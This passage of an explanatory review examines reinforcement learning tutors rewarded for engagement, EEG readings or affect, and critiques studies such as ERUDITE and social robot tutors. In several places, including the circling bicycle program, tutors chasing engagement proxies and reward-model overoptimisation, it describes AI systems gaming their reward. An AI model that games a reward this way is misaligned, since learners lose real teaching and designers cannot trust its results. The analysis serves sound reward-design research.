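Quiz rewards can also distort teaching more subtly. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained a tutor on simulated learners to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Each step lost the tutor 1 point, a correct quiz answer earned 1, and full mastery earned 500. A correct quiz answer therefore made up for the point lost on that step, while teaching and reviewing were worthwhile only if they brought mastery closer. The trained tutor reached mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37, and quizzes made up 36% to 39% of its actions,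 compared with a third in a fixed rotation. This shift is slight. The simulated learners also never forgot anything, so the tutor could not learn the value of review.

An estimate of mastery can include forgetting. The vocabulary tutor in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* assumes that the probability of recalling a word halves after a certain time, called its half-life, h. If the learner last saw the word t days ago, the probability of recall is p = 2^(−t/h). The reward for presenting the word is

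r = (1 − p) + β(h_after − h_before)

where β sets the weight of longer-lasting memory. For a word with a half-life of four days that the learner last saw four days ago, p is 0.5, so the first part of the reward is 0.5. If the review extends the half-life to seven days, the second part is 3β. Had the tutor presented the word after one day, the first part would have been only 0.16.

Without its second part, this reward would credit the tutor each time a learner relearns a forgotten word, but would not penalise it when the learner forgets the word. Rewarding a longer half-life counteracts this, and a simulation suggests that it matters. For one simulated learner, a tutor without the second part covered more words in the first week (326 against 288), but then had to spend much of the later course on review. The learner's final test score was 51.8, against 63.2 with the full reward. The estimates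 also depend on learners being honest and accurate, because the app asks them whether they remember a word and does not check the answer.

A band is easy to write as a formula:

r = −max(0, lower limit − e, e − upper limit)

With the band's limits set at 0.4 and 0.7, the quiz game in the invented example would score −0.2, while the harder problem and the worked example would both score zero. The band stops the reward from favouring the game but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so the tutor needs a measure of learning to choose between them.

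Designers often add engagement to a learning reward instead. The weight on engagement then determines how much learning the tutor will give up for more engagement. Suppose the tutor in the same example receives one unit of reward per test point plus w times the engagement reading. When attention is low, the game gives a higher reward than the worked example once w exceeds 5. Above 10, it does so whatever the learner's attention. A designer who chooses w without knowing these thresholds may change the whole policy by accident. Alternatively, designers can require a minimum amount of learning and maximise engagement subject to that requirement.

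### Shaping the reward without changing the goal

Sometimes a designer wants frequent engagement readings to speed up training, but does not want engagement to become a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this, now called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which assigns a number to each state according to how promising it looks. At every step the tutor receives its ordinary reward plus

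F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state it leaves and s′ the state it reaches. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from simply rescaling the reward, any other addition could make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about how learners respond.

Suppose the potential is the engagement reading, γ is 1, and engagement goes from 0.4 to 0.8 and back to 0.4. The tutor receives +0.4, then −0.4, for a net gain of zero. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with a direct reward, which depends on the current level of a quantity at each step. Under a direct reward, the same cycle yields 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 for two steps at a constant 0.4. Rewarding only rises would be worse, because the tutor could collect 0.4 repeatedly by boring the learner and then reviving their interest. In a case from 1998, Randløv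 and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

The method works with discounting too. With γ at 0.9, the engagement cycle earns 0.32 and then −0.44. After discounting the second amount, the total is −0.076, exactly what the tutor would receive if engagement stayed at 0.4 for both steps. In general, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains, all the intermediate terms cancel. Over a session of T steps the additions come to

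γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The tutor cannot change the starting state. The guarantee therefore depends on what happens at the end, and on the terms in between really cancelling. This leads to several conditions:

- The potential must stay within fixed limits, as an engagement score between 0 and 1 does.
- At the end of a session, the potential must have the same value whatever the tutor did, and designers usually set it to zero. Otherwise a tutor that starts at 0.4 could finish with an exciting video at 0.8 and keep the extra 0.4.
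- The addition must use the same γ as the rest of the objective. With γ at 1, the session must also come to an end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the original guarantee for problems that continue forever or have a final state that the program cannot leave.
- The potential must depend only on the state. Attention itself is hidden, so the designer has to include the reading, or the tutor's estimate of attention, in the state. The guarantee then applies to that enlarged problem.
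- If the potential changes during training, the number that the tutor gains on reaching a state must equal the number it loses on leaving. If a reading counts as 0.8 on arrival and recalibrating the headset then lowers it to 0.6, the tutor keeps 0.2 that it should have given back.

Shaping also needs a reward for actual learning alongside it. If engagement shaping is the only reward, every policy receives the same total from a given starting state, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

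In the simplest algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting training with the guess that engaged states are worth more, which experience can then correct. A good guess speeds up training, but a bad one may slow it down and takes data to correct. The theorem concerns the best policy, which a program trained on a few dozen learners may never find, so engagement could still affect what that program does. Bahrpeyma also describes experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

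### Engagement as the chance of continuing

The vocabulary tutor gives engagement another role, since it discounts future learning by the probability, p_stay, that the learner will continue:

Q(s, a) = r + p_stay × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here engagement means behaviour, namely whether the person carries on. It says nothing about interest or effort.

If every exercise has the same reward and the same chance of keeping the learner, the total value is r / (1 − p_stay). Invented numbers show what this does to the tutor's choices:

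| Exercise | Learning reward each time | Chance that the learner stays | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.95 | 12 |
| Game that teaches nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

The moderate exercise beats the hard one because the learner stays longer. The game keeps learners longest but has no value by itself. It can still be useful if it prevents a tired learner from leaving. If a moderate exercise would make half of tired learners quit, its value falls to 0.6 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.6, while a game that refreshes the learner first is worth 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. In that case, the tutor should offer the game once and then return to teaching.

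This is a better use of engagement than adding it to the reward, but it needs accurate estimates. If the tutor overestimates the chance of staying after a moderate exercise as 0.98 instead of 0.95, the value rises from 12 to 30. A small error can make undemanding material look much better than it is. The method also works better in an app that people can close at any time than in a classroom where they must stay. A bored pupil who cannot leave has a p_stay close to 1, so the formula would not reflect the boredom.

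The evidence for this design comes from simulation, based on 23 million study records from 33,700 users of MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app. These users had received words in random order, so the records include choices that the app's usual algorithm might have avoided. One simulator of learner behaviour trained the tutor, and a second one, built from other users' records, tested it. In the test, 1,000 simulated learners had 28 days to learn 1,000 words. With this tutor, 31.1% of the learners completed the course, against 11.2% with an earlier reinforcement learning scheduler that took no account of dropout. Average scores on the final exam were 55.9% and 22.4% respectively.

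Replacing the estimated probability with a fixed γ of 0.99 hurt performance more than removing any of the other parts tested. In the example the researchers traced, the version with a fixed γ introduced many difficult words early and the simulated learner quit. However, the exam included all the simulated learners, even those who had quit, so part of the higher score probably reflects more time spent studying. Both simulators share the same design, so if it misrepresents how people remember or why they leave, the test results will contain the same error. Only a trial with real learners could show whether people stay longer and remember more.

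### Adjusting the weights for each learner

Yuh and Jain's drone-landing tutor uses its signals as both observations and rewards. Tables for confidence, workload and stage of skill set the reward for each action in each state. For an overconfident beginner, negative feedback with the automatic co-pilot off earns 0.65 on the confidence part of the reward, and positive feedback with the co-pilot on earns 0.01. These numbers reflect the designers' view of good teaching, so the tutor earns reward for acting as they recommend, before anyone knows whether the learner has improved.

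The part intended to reward progress is also flawed, because it rewards the middle stage less than either end. It gives 1.0 for every attempt a beginner makes with the co-pilot on and for every attempt a skilled learner makes without it, but at most 0.55 at the stage in between. When all three parts are combined, with the equal weights that each learner starts with, the highest possible reward per attempt is 0.90 for a beginner, 0.65 at the middle stage and 1.00 at the top. The tutor therefore loses reward at first when a beginner improves, and recovers it only if the learner then spends long enough at the top. Whether this ever holds a learner back depends on how people respond to the tutor's actions, and many will improve regardless. Rewarding the change in stage, as Shen rewarded the change in level score, would avoid the problem.

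To adjust the weights, the program calculates after every ten attempts how far the learner is from each goal, using average ratings and scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

V₁ = (confidence − score)²

V₂ = (workload − (100 − score))²

V₃ = max(0, 85 − score)² + a penalty for inconsistent scores

Confidence should match the score, workload should fall as the score rises, and the score should reach 85. The program then works out a target weight for each goal:

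target weight for goal i = exp(0.25 Vᵢ) / [exp(0.25 V₁) + exp(0.25 V₂) + exp(0.25 V₃)]

and moves the actual weights towards these targets. A goal that the learner misses by more gets a higher weight. For someone with a score of 70, confidence of 50 and workload of 40, V₁ is 400 and V₂ is 100. V₃ is 225 if we leave out the penalty. The exponential turns these differences into enormous ratios, so almost all the target weight goes to confidence. In practice the formula selects one goal more than it balances three.

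All 40 participants used this adaptive tutor, so the trial had no comparison group. They made two attempts alone, 30 in three blocks with the tutor, and five more alone at the end. Within each block, the tutor controlled seven of the ten attempts. Yuh and Jain then grouped people according to the weights that the program had given them:

| Goal with the most weight | Learners | Average final score out of 1,000 |
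|---|---|---|
| Workload | 8 | 934 |
| Changed during training | 16 | 814 |
| Confidence | 9 | 793 |
| Stage of skill | 7 | 652 |

The difference between the workload and skill groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0065), but it doesn't show that emphasising workload helped people learn. The program sets the weights according to performance and emphasises skill mainly when scores are low, so weak performers end up in the skill group. Improvement from the first two attempts to the last five did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.42).

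Yuh and Jain take the lack of significant differences between most groups as a sign that everybody benefited from personalisation. That doesn't follow, since everybody used the same algorithm and some groups were very small. Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people whose weights changed did better than they would have with a fixed policy. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigns some learners to a tutor whose weights stay equal throughout, and tests both groups again some days later.

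## Training the tutor with people in the loop

After designers choose a reward, the tutor has to learn which actions earn it, and every action it tries uses a real learner's time. A program learning a video game can play millions of rounds, but a tutor may get only a few hundred learners, or a few decisions with each one. The choice of training method therefore depends largely on how much data the designers can collect.

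### How much data each method needs

A bandit needs the least data because it only compares actions, but it can still need a lot. If one hint leads 50% of pupils to solve the next problem and another leads 60%, a conventional trial would need nearly 400 pupils per hint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bandit shows the hint that is doing better more often as results come in, so fewer pupils get the worse one, but it still needs hundreds of results to identify the better hint reliably. Schmucker and colleagues had enough data because they had a million students, but a single school usually doesn't have enough.

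A tutor that learns while it teaches must also explore by sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best. The simplest rule picks an action at random with a small probability, ε, and otherwise picks the one that looks best. With five actions and ε at 0.2, the tutor gives learners one of the four apparently worse actions 16% of the time.

*Q-learning* handles sequences of decisions. It keeps a table with one value for each pair of state and action, and updates that value each time the tutor tries the pair. Unlike Yuh and Jain's tutor, it doesn't need a ready-made model of how learners change, but it needs a lot of data as a result. Yuh and Jain's 27 states and six actions make 162 pairs, so trying each pair ten times would take 1,620 decisions. Adding another three-level signal, such as fatigue, would triple that number. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural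 network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The network also needs data to learn which states are similar.

Planning with a learner model needs less data because it makes more assumptions. The designer first estimates how learners change, sometimes just by counting. If pupils got a type of problem wrong 200 times and got the next one right on 80 of those occasions, the estimated chance of moving from wrong to right is 0.4. The program then calculates the best policy for learners who behave like the model. Bayesian knowledge tracing uses only four numbers per skill, and a designer can turn it into a policy by adding a rule such as "set problems on this skill until the estimate exceeds 0.95". This amounts to a reward of 1 for each skill that passes the threshold. The risk is that real learners differ from the model, for example by forgetting.

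Designers can also train a policy on records of past lessons, so that no learner has to sit through the tutor's early mistakes. The difficulty is that the old tutor often did something different from what the new policy would do. *Importance sampling* deals with this by giving more weight to past students whose lessons resemble the new policy's choices. The weight for student i is a product over all the decisions in the lesson:

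wᵢ = Π π(a | s) / p(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and p is the probability that the old tutor would take it. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the students' rewards, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The old tutor might have tossed a coin at each step to choose between a worked example and a problem, while the new policy always makes a definite choice. A student's weight then doubles each time the two choices match and falls to zero at the first mismatch. After ten decisions, one student in 1,024 will on average have matched on every choice, so records of 5,000 students would contain about five useful ones. Logs therefore work best for short lessons and for policies close to the old one. They contain no evidence about actions that the old tutor never took.

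Simulated learners are easy to generate in unlimited numbers. Any one simulator may be wrong, so it is sensible to test each policy on several different learner models and keep a policy that does well on all of them.

### When these tutors have beaten a baseline

A review published in 2019 gathered 41 experiments that compared a policy found by reinforcement learning, broadly defined, with at least one other way of ordering instruction, called a baseline. In 21 experiments, at least one learned policy beat every baseline on some outcome, usually a test score or the time students took to master the material. Four more found a benefit only for weaker students. In one experiment, a baseline beat the learned policy by using a more refined model of memory, even though that model had not been fitted to any data.

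Success depended heavily on the subject matter. Learned policies did better in 11 of 14 experiments on paired associates, such as foreign words and their translations. Atkinson's German vocabulary experiment was one of these. Here a designer can treat each word separately and draw on good psychological models of forgetting. In another ten experiments, the tutor chose the type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem. Learned policies had a clear advantage in four of these, and a clear advantage for weaker students in four others. When the tutor had to order topics that build on each other, as in fractions, no learned policy clearly beat all its baselines. In that case the state depends on everything the student has done so far, and estimating its effects may take far more data than a typical study collects.

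Of the experiments that found a benefit, 71% compared the tutor only with random order or other policies with no record of success, versus 35% of the remaining experiments. Random order isn't always bad, since it tends to space out repetitions of a word, but beating it doesn't show that a tutor improves on an experienced teacher's plan. Results were weaker in classrooms, where only three of 15 experiments found a clear advantage and four found one for weaker students.

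Two of the 41 experiments rewarded something other than learning. One tutor reduced the time students spent on each problem. The other increased the number of levels players completed in an educational game, and beat a sequence designed by experts. Both tutors improved what they were rewarded for, but neither result shows that students learned more.

The reviewers also reported their own failures with a fractions tutor. Their first policy did well in simulation with a single learner model, but the trial found no significant difference. For a second trial they chose a policy that did well in simulations with several models, and again found no difference. They later concluded that the new students differed from those whose data the models were based on, and that the problems came in a different order. Testing against several models helps only if at least one of them resembles the real class.

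Results since then have also been mixed. Schmucker and colleagues improved success within practice sessions at very large scale. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study in which working adults learned linear algebra better and more efficiently. The paper's own trial used deep reinforcement learning with far fewer learners.

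### A maths tutor trained on 269 children

As part of a story, children in grades 3 to 5 worked out the volume and weight of a box of chocolates in six steps. A chat character, the AI guide, answered their messages. The program chose between four kinds of reply: a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement, or a smiling face. It had eight observations, including the child's grade, pre-test score, maths anxiety and number of failed attempts. It also had automatic scores for the mood of the child's messages.

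After each child finished, the program received this reward:

R = Σ max(0, postᵢ − preᵢ) − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if the child quit

The sum runs over the eight questions on the test. A child who gets two more questions right than before, takes ten hints and marks five replies as helpful gives the program a reward of 2 − 0.13 + 0.5 = 2.37. This reward gives the most weight to learning, but ten clicks on "helpful" add as much as one more right answer. The formula also ignores questions that a child got right before the lesson and wrong afterwards, so lucky guesses on the second test raise the reward and unlucky ones don't lower it. A child who gains one answer and loses another adds 1 to the reward without any change in score.

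Ruan and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, which makes replies more likely when the reward is better than expected but discourages large changes in any one update. A couple of hundred simulated children were enough to train a small network, but performance with real children was still fluctuating after 28 updates, each based on about ten children. New recruitment sources had changed the mix of children during the study, and ten children are too few to average out the differences between them.

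The researchers therefore stopped the online training and fitted a smaller network to imitate the changing policy's average behaviour. A second trial tested this fixed version on new children from a wider range of incomes and places.

| Trial | Children analysed (tutor, control) | Average gain with tutor | Average gain in control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy still learning | 258, 68 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
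| Fixed policy | 17, 18 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.28 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's title refers to children who scored 0 to 2 out of 8 on the pre-test. With the tutor, these children gained about two points in both trials, which at least doubled their average score. But very low scores tend to rise on a second test by chance, so the gains need to be compared with the control group's. That group had only about 14 such children in the first trial and five in the second. One comparison was significant at first, but not after Ruan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

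The control group also had no story, guide or hints, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Children with the tutor spent about 39 minutes on the task, compared with 10 in the control group. Ruan and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the result, because stronger children also spent longer and didn't benefit as much. But the weakest children may have had the most to gain from extra time and help. Giving a second group the same story and four replies in random order would have separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra time and help.

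Ruan and colleagues then examined which observations influenced the fixed policy's replies. The pre-test score and maths anxiety mattered most, and the rest had little or no effect. Those two measures don't change during the lesson, so the policy mainly adapted to the kind of child it was teaching and made little use of information about how the lesson was going.

### ERUDITE: a tutor that reads "learning" from EEG

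*ERUDITE* (Taherisadr, Al Faruque and Elmalaki, 2023) describes a tutor that uses EEG to judge whether a person is learning, then changes how it presents a lecture. The paper reports that the tutor improved learning performance by an average of 26% across 15 people.

The training data came from a card game, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Ten players had to work out a hidden rule for matching cards, such as matching by colour, from feedback on whether each choice was right. The researchers labelled five right choices in a row as "learning" and a wrong choice as "not learning". Once players had found the rule, average power between 10 and 25 Hz at an electrode on the front of the head was 60% to 76% higher, depending on the session. Using data from that electrode, the best classifier identified the label correctly about 84% of the time. But the researchers didn't use separate people for training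 and testing, so this result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a new person.

The label is a larger problem, because someone who gets five cards right in a row has already found the rule. The classifier may therefore be detecting success or confidence rather than learning in progress, and a person hearing a familiar lecture could produce the same signal. Taherisadr and colleagues then used the classifier with a different headset on people watching lectures, with no second-by-second record of learning to check it against. The classifier's frequency range also overlaps with the range that muscle activity contaminates.

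A second classifier estimates drowsiness. The researchers trained it on five people who rated their own sleepiness every ten minutes. A questionnaire measures motion sickness, because one of the tutor's options is virtual reality. Each of the three measures has two values, which gives eight states:

| State | EEG reading | Alertness | Motion sickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Learning | Alert | No |
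| 7 | Learning | Alert | Yes |
| 6 | Learning | Drowsy | No |
| 5 | Learning | Drowsy | Yes |
| 4 | Not learning | Alert | No |
| 3 | Not learning | Alert | Yes |
| 2 | Not learning | Drowsy | No |
| 1 | Not learning | Drowsy | Yes |

The tutor updates the state every ten minutes, using a majority vote over the classifier's four-second readings. It then takes one of five actions: give a break, switch virtual reality on, switch it off, change the content, or change nothing. The state leaves out whether virtual reality is already on, so the same action can have different effects in the same state.

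The reward adds the change in quiz score to the change in state. Each question gained or lost in a ten-question quiz counts as 10 points, and each step up or down the table counts as 12.5. State 5 ranks above state 4, so the tutor earns reward when an alert, comfortable person becomes drowsy and sick, provided the EEG reading changes to "learning".

After each stage, the program makes the standard Q-learning correction:

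new Q = Q + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q]

The step size, α, sets how far the old value moves towards the new evidence. In an example from the paper, the first participant fell from state 8 to state 4 and scored 20 percentage points lower on the quiz. Taherisadr and colleagues give the rewards as −40 and −20, a total of −60, although four steps of 12.5 would make the first part −50. If the old value was 50, the best value available in the next state was 30, the step size was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.9, the update is

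50 + 0.1 × (−60 + 0.9 × 30 − 50) = 50 − 8.3 = 41.7

The action now looks slightly worse in that state, but it would take several more bad results before the tutor stopped choosing it. ERUDITE actually used a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.001, which would give 44.5. At that discount factor, the next state's value of 30 adds only 0.03, so the program is practically a bandit that takes the learner's state into account.

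Eight states and five actions make 40 state-action pairs for each person. A lecture has five stages, so it can cover at most five pairs, and three lectures can cover at most 15. The small step size makes the shortage worse, because after five updates to the same pair at a step size of 0.05, the starting value still makes up 77% of the estimate. Yet Taherisadr and colleagues list a best action in all eight states for each of the 15 people, along with the states that follow. Five stages cannot produce such a table, and the paper describes no other source of data for it. Pooling everyone's stages would help, but pooled data could not support the paper's main claim of a separate policy for each person.

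The 26% figure has three problems. It combines quiz results with the tutor's state score, so it could rise without any gain in knowledge. It also compares each person with their first ten minutes, when they watched an ordinary video. No control group watched the same lectures without the tutor, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain, if any, came from people getting used to the quizzes or from easier later material. Finally, the quizzes came straight after each stage, so even an improvement in quiz results alone would be weak evidence of lasting learning.

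Virtual reality may also raise the state score directly. In an earlier experiment, Taherisadr and colleagues showed 15 people the same material as ordinary video and in virtual reality. Virtual reality raised average power between 10 and 25 Hz by about half in two sessions, from 0.079 to 0.118 and from 0.081 to 0.122. The classifier had learned to recognise "learning" from recordings with high power in this range. The increase might come from the richer images, from eye and head movements, or from the headset pressing on the sensors. Any of these could change the reading from "not learning" to "learning". That change moves the person four states up the table and earns 50 points, as much as five more right quiz answers.

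The published policies fit this explanation. Switching on virtual reality was the best action for 13 of the 15 people in state 4, where the person is alert but not "learning", and for 12 in state 2. The policies also fit the more favourable explanation that virtual reality helps people learn, since people in the earlier experiment answered about 20% better after virtual reality, on three questions per video. To tell the two apart, the researchers could show people material they already know in both formats. If the classifier still detected more "learning" in virtual reality, the format would be producing the signal.

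### Ratings and brain signals as feedback

ERUDITE uses brain activity to assess the learner, but another line of research uses a person's reactions to assess the program. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) divides these reactions into three kinds. Explicit feedback is a deliberate message, such as pressing a button. Implicit feedback comes from social cues such as facial expression or tone of voice. Intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals that the person produces automatically.

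The best-known method for explicit feedback is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the program act and rates what it does. The program learns to predict these ratings and favours the actions with the highest predicted ratings. A teacher could train a tutor this way, and the program would get feedback on each choice without waiting for a test. But rating takes up the teacher's time. At one rating every 30 seconds, a teacher would give 120 in an hour, fewer than the 162 pairs in Yuh and Jain's table. Ratings from learners, such as the children's clicks on "helpful", are easier to collect but less reliable.

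Brain signals could spare people the effort of rating. When people notice an error, their EEG shows an error-related potential, a dip within about 0.3 seconds followed by a peak. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded these signals from five people who watched a program play three simple games, including a maze game. The program made a move every 1.5 seconds, and each recording took less than 15 minutes. A detector trained on one game also worked on the others without retraining.

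Detectors of this kind make mistakes, and the rarer the program's errors, the larger the share of alarms that are false. In an invented example, a detector judges 80% of both right and wrong moves correctly, and the program makes one wrong move in ten. Out of 100 moves, the detector flags eight of the ten wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the signals instead of relying on each one separately. They showed people sample games in advance, used all the signals to estimate which moves a good player would prefer, and added a reward based on this estimate to the game's own. Training was 2.25 times faster, and the researchers needed about 76% fewer human reactions than when they collected one for every move. Such an extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it follows the rules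 of potential-based shaping.

Blood flow in the brain is a slower signal, taking several seconds to respond, but it may carry similar information. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, measured it at the front of the brain in 25 people while they watched or controlled a simulated robot, a lunar lander or a video game bird. Their models distinguished good play from bad more accurately than chance, but most of them transferred poorly to new people and new tasks. The researchers have not yet used the signal to train a program.

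The observers in all these experiments understand the task. A pupil often doesn't, and the error signal reflects what the person believes is wrong. A pupil who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 might produce an error signal on seeing the correct answer, 5/6. A tutor penalised for such signals would learn to avoid correcting misconceptions. The method therefore suits a teacher watching the tutor better than a pupil using it, although a teacher can also give feedback by pressing a button.

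### Robots rewarded for children's engagement

Research on social robots has gone furthest in using a learner's reactions as reward. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, placed a small furry robot in three preschool classrooms for two months. Children aged 3 to 5 played a tablet game that taught Spanish words, and the robot played alongside them. A phone analysed each child's face to estimate engagement, from 0 to 100, and valence (how positive the expression was), from −100 to 100.

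The robot's reward was

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

A neutral face with engagement at 50 earns 50 points, while a smile with valence at 60 and engagement at 80 earns 32 + 48 = 80. The formula does not include learning. The robot observed whether the child's last answer was right and whether the child had just touched the tablet, but neither affected the reward. Combined with three levels of valence and two of engagement, these observations made 24 states. The robot had seven possible responses, from excitement to a yawn, including doing nothing, so it had 168 state-response pairs to learn for each child. To reduce the training needed, Gordon and colleagues started the robot with a policy that roughly mirrored the child's mood, then adjusted it through training.

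The robot learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. SARSA updates each value using the action the program takes next, whereas Q-learning assumes it will take the best one. The robot chose its actions at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% from the third onwards. For comparison, other children played with a robot that kept the starting policy throughout. This is a much better control than ERUDITE had, because only the training differed between the two groups' robots.

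Thirty-four children took part, and the analysis included the 27 who completed at least three sessions. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose with the personalised robot and fell with the non-personalised one, a significant difference. The children also learned new Spanish words, but the advantage Gordon and colleagues report for personalisation is in valence, which was part of the reward. The trial therefore shows that training can raise what the designers reward. Part of the rise may reflect a poor start, since the personalised robot acted mostly at random in the first session and much less so in the last. Engagement had more weight than valence in the reward, but only valence changed reliably right after the robot's gestures.

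In *Task Engagement as Personalization Feedback for Socially-Assistive Robots and Cognitive Training*, Tsiakas, Abujelala and Makedon (2018) applied a similar idea to a robot that coaches people through a sequence-learning task, using the trainee's engagement as feedback to adapt the training. They collected data from real users, grouped the users by behaviour, and trained personalised policies on simulated users. Training on simulated users avoids the shortage of data on each new person, but it doesn't show that real trainees would improve.

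Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, used children's verbal and nonverbal cues to personalise a robot companion for early literacy. Ruan and colleagues count this work among the promising results for reinforcement learning because preschoolers learned more words. This gain is stronger evidence for an engagement signal than a rise in smiles would be, since word learning is separate from the children's reactions to the robot. However, *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024) reviews studies of robots that teach children and finds that a good emotional response to a robot does not necessarily come with better learning, nor better learning with a good emotional response.

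## How rewarding engagement can mislead the tutor

A tutor rewarded for engagement can teach very little even when the sensor is accurate and engaged learners really do learn more.

### A toy lesson

Imagine a lesson with six slots. In each slot the tutor chooses retrieval practice (answering questions from memory), a worked example, or an animated story about the topic. The figures are invented:

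| Activity | Engagement reading | Points gained on a later test, per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval practice | 0.50 | 3 |
| Worked example | 0.60 | 2 |
| Animated story | 0.85 | 0.5 |

Six slots of retrieval practice yield 18 points. A tutor rewarded only for engagement fills all six slots with stories, which yield 3.

Adding learning to the reward brings back the problem of choosing the weight. Let the reward for each slot be

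w × engagement + (1 − w) × points / 3

where dividing by 3 puts both parts on a scale from 0 to 1. At w = 0.70, retrieval practice earns 0.650 and the story 0.645. At w = 0.71, they earn 0.645 and 0.652. The best choice flips at about 0.704, so a change of 0.01 in the weight can cut the lesson's value from 18 points to 3. Worked examples never earn the most at any weight, so there is no intermediate stage to warn a designer who is raising w gradually.

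A validation study might not reveal the problem either. Suppose half the lessons in the study use retrieval practice and half use worked examples. Within each activity, half the learners have readings 0.2 above that activity's average and gain one point more than average, while the other half have readings 0.2 below and gain one point less. Across all the lessons, engagement and learning have a correlation of 0.76, which looks like excellent evidence for the sensor. But worked examples still have higher readings than retrieval practice and teach less, and the story, which the study didn't include, has the highest readings of all. The positive correlation comes from differences between learners doing the same activity, so it doesn't show that the readings can help the tutor choose between activities.

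A tutor rewarded for engagement may favour lessons that students like more but learn less from. *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) tested two versions of a web-based decimals tutor on 390 middle school students. One group solved problems, and the other found and fixed errors in solutions to the same problems. The groups did equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the error-fixing group was ahead by 0.33 standard deviations. The problem-solving group liked its lessons slightly more.

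In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) used software to estimate from the logs of this research how confused and frustrated the students had been. The error-fixing group showed more confusion and frustration, and it learned more. Yet students with more of these feelings tended to score lower on both tests. A designer who saw only that correlation might penalise the tutor for confusing people, and the tutor would then choose ordinary problem solving, which taught less.

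### Goodhart's law in four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. All four can affect a tutor, often at the same time.

In the **regressional** case, choosing the option that scores highest on a proxy also selects for error in the proxy. Suppose a designer tries ten lesson designs and keeps the most engaging, and that engagement and learning are jointly normal across designs with a correlation of 0.3. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen design's expected gain is 1.54 standard deviations in engagement but only 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 in learning. Choosing by learning would have gained the full 1.54. With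 1,000 designs, the figures are 3.24 for engagement and 0.97 for learning.

The proxy still helps in this case, though by less than the readings suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Applying the same discount to every reading leaves the same design ranked first, so discounting changes the choice only when some readings are less reliable than others, for example because one design has had five learners and another 500.

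In an **extremal** failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. In an invented example, an engagement level e yields 12e − 10e² test points. Learners at 0.2 gain 2 points and learners at 0.5 gain 3.5, so a designer with data from that range might draw a straight line and expect 6 points at 1.0. The formula gives only 2, so the straight line was too simple a model. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it. Very high engagement scores could cross such a boundary if they came mostly from muscle activity.

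In the **causal** case, attention and learning can go together without one causing the other. A pupil who is interested in chemistry may both pay attention and do extra practice, so attention predicts learning in the records. A tutor that adds sound effects may raise attention without raising interest, so the pupil does no extra practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

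**Adversarial** failure happens when people manipulate the proxy to serve their own goals. If a bored expression brings an easier problem, some pupils will learn to look bored. A company paid by the engaged minute has a similar incentive to choose a sensor that gives high readings. Pupils in an early trial may not know what the sensor does, so the proxy can work in the trial and fail later, once people have worked out how it responds.

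The tutor still teaches something in the regressional case, but in the other three, more optimisation can reduce learning, and records of ordinary lessons may contain no sign that it will.

### Three routes to a higher reading

A tutor can raise an engagement score from 0.5 to 0.7 by changing the sensor signal, the learner's arousal or the lesson, and it receives the same reward in each case.

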